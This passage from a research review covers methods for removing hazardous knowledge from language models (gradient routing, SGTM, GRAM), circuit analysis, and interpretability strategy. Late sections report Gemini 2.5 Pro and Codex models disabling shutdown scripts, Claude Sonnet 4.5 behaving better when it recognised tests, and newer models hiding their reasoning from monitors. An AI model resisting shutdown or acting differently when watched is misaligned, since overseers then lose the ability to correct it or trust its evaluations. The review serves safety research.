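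Deleting the chosen neurons can also damage a model's other abilities, so it may need further training to repair them. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts and 0.03 higher on web text. Some of the removal was therefore selective, but most of the initial effect was general damage.

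### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their largest model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge to remove. What happens during training depends on the example's label:

| Example | Reserved weights in the forward pass | Weights that the example updates |
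| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as target knowledge | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other knowledge | Set to zero | Other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

The rule for target examples keeps their content out of the rest of the model. Setting the reserved weights to zero on other examples trains the rest of the model to work without those weights, so that deleting them later does less damage. After training, the researchers delete the reserved weights by permanently setting them to zero.

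The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at a layer's activations. Backpropagation computes earlier layers' gradients from those of later layers, so this also changes the updates to earlier weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that should not change. It also covers every layer, whereas the original left some weights open to updates from target text. When Shilov and colleagues used the original version to train a model on Wikipedia, its final losses were about the same as those a model trained without biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

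### The absorption effect

Cloud and colleagues proposed that even when unlabelled target text can update every weight, much of its content ends up in the reserved weights. They called this absorption. In their explanation, labelled examples create useful features in the reserved weights, and those features then help the model predict related text that has no label. Because the model already predicts that text fairly well, the other weights don't learn the same features.

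In a toy model of the last step, the probability of the right word is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + f)), where f comes from the reserved weights and r from the others. Training pushes r up with a strength of 1 − p. If r and f are both 0, p is 0.5 and the push on r is 0.5. If labelled examples have already raised f to 3 while r is still 0, p is about 0.95 and the push on r is only about 0.05.

Absorption can also extend to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

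Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. With all the masks turned off, Spanish text produced larger gradients relative to weight size in the reserved weights than in the others. English text did the opposite. However, the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish was stored in them.

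They measured how much did settle there with a quantity called leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish / unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, those 144 million unlabelled tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models. Filtering out the labelled Spanish and training normally on the rest would instead give a leakage of 1, by definition.

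These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has relevant knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments but not in these measurements.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage in a larger model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP block for every domain that developers might want to remove. Text from a domain always updates its own module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. They trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and scored the removal by

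compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / its full training

A lower ratio on removed domains is better. With half the labels missing, GRAM's ratio was 0.60 and filtering's was 0.85. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts. Roland and colleagues leave that case open. The reserved weights may also absorb unusual texts least well.

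### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The most detailed comparison with filtering uses 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues targeted biology articles, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. A weak filter removed only these articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain biology.

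The table shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to match each result. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else. Negative figures mean the method did better than ordinary training, because the filtered models were trained on other topics with the compute saved on biology. The last column comes from a relearning test in which half of the text was biology.

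| Method | Biology | Related topics | General topics | Steps to relearn biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU, after ordinary training | – | – | – | 50 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more related knowledge than the strict filter, but lost a little general knowledge. Both filters already removed nearly all the biology by this measure, so SGTM had little room to improve on them. In 350 steps, the SGTM model processed 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds as many as in the whole training set.

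SGTM could be slow to relearn biology only because its model is weaker overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their performance on general topics was about the same as the SGTM model's. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easier to recover.

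The comparison with RMU unfairly favors SGTM in one respect, because RMU had to remove biology from a model that had learned it properly. The SGTM model's figure for biology was already 85% before anyone deleted the reserved weights, so it had never learned the subject properly. Much of its resistance to relearning may therefore come from having learned little biology.

This also limits a use that Shilov and colleagues suggest, which is to give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else the version with the weights deleted. For that purpose, they tried reserving 256 neurons per layer and letting all the text update the embeddings and the second matrix of each MLP block. The biology figure was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. The full model was much better at biology, but deletion removed less biology knowledge than filtering would have.

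### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that knowledge is harder to remove when it is entangled with knowledge they want to keep. Earlier studies tested this by varying the data or the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, instead varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They used SGTM only to separate biology from other knowledge and never deleted the reserved weights.

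To check this, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over each text sample, giving one point per sample. They then measured how far apart the points for different topics were, for example by comparing the spread within each topic group with the distance between groups. By all three measures, more SGTM moved biology further from the other topics. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall roughly into an entangled group and a separated one. Related and general topics also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

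Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without specifying which weights SGTM had reserved. Lee and colleagues had used two of them, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and RMU. The third, weight divergence regularization (WDR), trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. It minimizes retain loss − λ × (root mean square change in the weights).

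They tried four to six settings of each method and ran each setting with five random seeds. The table compares the damage to other knowledge once the biology loss had risen by 0.4.

| Method | General topics: damage in the most separated models | Related topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WGA | About 4 times lower than in the most entangled model | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, also with overlapping errors |
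| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest evidence, because RMU's fourfold difference is between two very small amounts of damage, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the separated ones.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because changing the training procedure may also have altered other properties of the models. The models probably differed in how much biology they knew, since SGTM considerably slowed the learning of biology in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Raising the loss by 0.4 may not be the same task in a model that knows less. Each level of SGTM also had only one trained model, and the five seeds repeated only the unlearning.

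The experiment is still the best evidence that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. It fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning worked no better when it targeted the neurons where they had stored the facts. Separating knowledge during training may help even if targeting unlearning at the knowledge's location does not. But Wybitul and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so their results show how much damage unlearning did, but not whether it really removed the biology knowledge.

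### What the approach costs

Developers have to choose the target before training. GRAM can reserve modules for several domains in one run, but the model will have no module to delete for a danger that nobody anticipated. Weight-sparse training doesn't require a target, but the whole model needs far more compute.

Developers also need labels, though not for every example. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology content, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related method for isolating memorized text, which works less well when the labels identifying repeated passages are inconsistent.

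Better labels would help filtering too, and might remove the need for reserved weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, using classifiers that need only a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Another simple alternative is to train on filtered data and then add a LoRA for each sensitive domain. Roland and colleagues found that this matched GRAM from 50 million to 5 billion parameters when labels were complete, but GRAM did better when labels were missing or several domains were active at once. They do not yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

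Finally, none of these methods helps with a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly address this limitation for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLP blocks, or experts. They copy the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. They then train the model further, updating only the copies on hazardous text and only the originals on general text.

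Deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions only from 83.2% to 62.9%. A round of RMU after the deletion lowered it to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU alone, with the same settings, lowered it to 41.6%. Moving the knowledge therefore helped, but much of it had stayed in the original weights.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out life-science material. Accuracy rose only to 42.8% when they put the copies back during this training and deleted them afterwards. It rose to 63.0% when they fine-tuned the model without the copies, compared with 78.8% after RMU alone. The 42.8% figure applies to a developer who still has the copies. Anyone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them, and could include life-science material.

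## Which behaviours suit narrow methods, and when is fuller understanding worth its cost?

Reserving weights for dangerous knowledge works only if developers can name that knowledge before training. A circuit search likewise needs a behaviour that researchers can specify in advance, along with a short answer that is clearly right or wrong, a counterfactual prompt that closely matches the original, and a model that already does the task well. Many behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception, don't meet these conditions. Researchers have had some success studying those behaviours with simpler tools. The case for fuller understanding rests mainly on problems that nobody yet knows how to specify.

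### What makes a behaviour tractable

Even a simple task takes some preparation. For the two-name task in MIB, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 sentences and used only names that are a single token in every model they tested. If a name took three tokens, the first would affect the model's predictions of the other two, and the researchers would have to decide how to combine the three tokens' scores.

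The benchmark's colour questions test only whether a model can find the right option and give its letter. For example, a prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and lists four colours, each labelled with a letter, so the model needs no knowledge of boxes. The counterfactuals change the letters or the order of the options.

A counterfactual must also differ from the original sentence before the point where the model answers. BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences, contains "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and the same sentence ending in "picture". The two are identical up to the last word, so patching activations from one into the other before that word would change nothing.

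The last condition is that the model can do the task. Mueller and colleagues add that it should also do well on the counterfactuals. The table shows how often each model generated the right answer.

| Model | Two names | Colours | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small (0.1 billion parameters) | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
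| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 99% | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion) | 82% | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |

The search algorithm ranks edges whatever the model's accuracy, so it would return a circuit for GPT-2 Small on the colour questions, but that circuit could not explain how a model answers them. GPT-2 answered only 6% of them correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it presumably often wrote something other than one of the four letters. Qwen-2.5 is only a few times larger and got every colour question right, so a small model may still be able to do a task that GPT-2 can't.

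Few tasks meet all the conditions, and researchers tend to reuse them. Mueller and colleagues chose the colour and science questions because hardly anyone had studied them, and they warn that reusing the same tasks can produce methods that work only on those tasks.

Researchers may want to know whether a model behaves worse when it believes that nobody is testing it. The behaviour may consist of dozens of actions, none of which is wrong by itself. A counterfactual would have to change only the model's belief. The model may misbehave in only a few runs out of a hundred, and researchers may not know beforehand what form the misbehaviour will take.

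### One task in four models

Some behaviours fall in between. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for something like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like "storm". Many nouns would do in either case, so the researchers replaced the single right answer with two lists of 400 to 450 nouns each:

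score = average logit of the animate nouns − average logit of the inanimate nouns

A model gets a pair of prompts right if the score is positive after "inspected" and negative after "flooded". Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-2 Small got 49.5% of the pairs right, and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters got between 45.1% and 49.7%. These percentages may understate what the models can do, because a model with a strong general preference for one list would fail even if the verb shifted its predictions in the right direction. The researchers kept only the pairs that each model got right, so their circuits don't explain the errors.

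The smallest circuit EAP-IG found with a faithfulness of at least 85% contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other groups of 20 did far less damage. New searches without the removed edges found no strong backup circuit.

The four circuits have a similar overall structure. The first MLP block matters a lot but has little direct effect on the choice of noun. Later MLP blocks push the logits towards one list or the other. Attention heads seem mostly to carry information from the verb to the end of the prompt, and they attend to nearly the same words in both prompts of a pair.

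This is modest evidence that a mechanism in GPT-2 Small recurs in larger models. The first MLP block is also important for the two-name task, so its role here may be unrelated to animacy. EAP-IG also tends to select MLP blocks whatever the task, as Li and Subramani found in Gemma-2. The researchers found that the two kinds of verb already form separate groups before the first layer, but the model has only looked up each word's embedding by then, and many pairs of word lists with different meanings would probably separate there too.

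Punzo and colleagues also tested each circuit after switching to BLiMP's sentences, after replacing common nouns with named people and things as answers, and after making both changes. The table shows each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | Named answers | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
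| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The fall in the GPT-2 circuit's score from 95% to 5% could come from a change in its general preference for people or things when the answers became names, rather than a total breakdown. The BLiMP sentences seem always to call for an animate noun, so a circuit that favoured people whatever the verb would score close to 100% on them, and one that favoured things would score close to 0%. The test with named answers is more informative because it keeps the contrast between verbs, and all four circuits retained part of the behaviour on that test.

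These circuits can't be moved directly from one model to another, since head 6 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, for example, has no counterpart in Llama. A description of the procedure a circuit carries out can still carry over, as it did between stages of training in the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied. A stronger test would use GPT-2's animacy circuit to predict which unusual sentences will mislead a larger model, and then check the predictions.

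### The case for simple methods first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that models like GPT-2 Small are a good place to start. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues explain why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and look for a proxy task, something they can measure in today's models to track progress towards that goal. They first try the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only where these fail.

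Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations made it less inclined to treat the tests as tests, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the increase. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

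A steering vector uses matched prompts, as activation patching does, but doesn't require finding which heads or edges produce the behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes that a very simple tool succeeded where years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed nothing.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports this. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to break any activation into interpretable features. At first it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant or how small it had to be.

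The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place. Nanda concludes that autoencoders help when researchers have no hypothesis, but work less well than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. This fits MIB's finding that autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating chosen variables.

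Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told partway through a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Follow-up work by Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

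The DeepMind team excludes GPT-2 Small and toy models from the settings it considers reliably useful, because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced models. It accepts that good projects are possible in such models but wants a stronger case for why they matter. The objection is serious for the best-known circuits, since most of them come from GPT-2 Small. It applies less to tests of the methods themselves. If faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits in GPT-2, researchers have reason to check it before trusting it in other models.

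### What simple methods might miss

A proxy task can stop measuring progress towards the goal once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it is about to lie. The detector would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to test on different kinds of data, but this works only if someone thinks of the right test.

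Proxies for successful unlearning can easily mislead. Some of Guo and colleagues' models, for example, still gave "forgotten" answers to multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. The benchmark scores for these models suggested success, and finding the problem required looking inside them.

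Optimising for proxies sometimes works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. Their best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The study did not involve interpretability, and it covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

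For problems that nobody can specify yet, the DeepMind team recommends open exploration, usually for about two weeks, in a setting likely to resemble future systems. Researchers then look for a task that confirms their findings. The task can be a simple prediction that changing one thing inside the model will have a particular effect, so a discovery about a mechanism can count even if it has no immediate use. This partly addresses the worry that interpretability will be judged only by whether it beats methods that take less work. A correct account of the two-name circuit, for instance, might never outperform a probe at anything useful.

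Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives exploration more weight. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In one example of exploration, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. However, researchers had planted those behaviours, and a naturally occurring one might leave fainter traces.

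A deeper objection is that nobody can predict which basic research will prove useful. One commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that AI safety need not be different.

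The DeepMind team agrees that the first commenter's kind of argument might be right, and it wants part of the field to pursue basic science. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work even without encouragement, because they enjoy it. The two-week limit is meant to make researchers decide whether to continue, and they can if they see progress. The claim that the field has too much basic research rests largely on impressions, and the DeepMind team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

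### When fuller understanding is worth the cost

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two teams' positions are not independent, since Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind essay. But Anthropic's reasons include a development that weakens part of DeepMind's advice. The shutdown experiment was easy to interpret because Gemini wrote down what it was trying to do, whereas Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

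Tools that read a model's activations therefore matter more than they did in 2025, though they need not explain everything. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which translates the activations at each layer into words for concepts the model may be representing. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Such a tool could show that a model is representing the concept of a test without showing how it detected the test.

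A claim that a model has no hidden goal is much harder to support. Tests of particular behaviours can't establish it, because the goal might appear only in situations nobody tested. Ruling out hidden goals was one of the original hopes for complete reverse-engineering. The DeepMind team now thinks of networks as having a readable structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that interpretability has made little progress on. Whether that tail can be ignored depends on what might be in it, and Braun and colleagues found that supposedly irrelevant parts can override a circuit.

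Covering the tail could also become easier. Africa (2026) points out in *David Africa's Shortform* that if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, understanding a whole network may be far more feasible than researchers had assumed, but notes that this is still speculative. With today's methods, a fuller account is easiest to justify for a claim about everything a model might do, or before deleting weights that other abilities may depend on. For most other purposes, a method that takes less work is enough, and the table lists one with some support for each kind of task.

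| Task | Method | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain a choice between two one-token answers | Search for edges with EAP-IG | Mueller and colleagues: best average scores among the methods compared |
| Explain a preference between two kinds of word | The same search, with logits averaged over many words | Punzo and colleagues: circuits in all four models, with uneven transfer |
| Predict how a behaviour will fail on new prompts | Find a circuit in a weight-sparse model | Gao and colleagues: correctly predicted errors on long nested lists |
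| Replace a single fact | Edit one fixed layer chosen for the model | Datta and colleagues: almost as good as the best layer for each fact on CounterFact |
| Remove facts from an existing model | Train the fact-lookup layers | Guo and colleagues: better than traced components, with less evidence against training all weights |
| Remove knowledge chosen before training | Reserve weights for it | Shilov and colleagues: removed about as much as filtering the data |
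| Detect a known kind of harmful text | Train a classifier on labelled examples | Shone and Dunlap: usually better than selected neurons |
| Suppress a known concept, such as being tested | Subtract a steering vector | Nanda: exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed |
| Explain a strange action when the model writes out its reasoning | Read the reasoning, then change the prompt | The DeepMind team: explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown |
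| Look for concepts that nobody expected | Use a sparse autoencoder | Nanda: useful for forming hypotheses, weaker once the concept is known |
| Reduce a failure that benchmarks already measure | Train against several benchmarks at once | Chen, Wen and Kirchner: improvements carried over to new tests and larger models |
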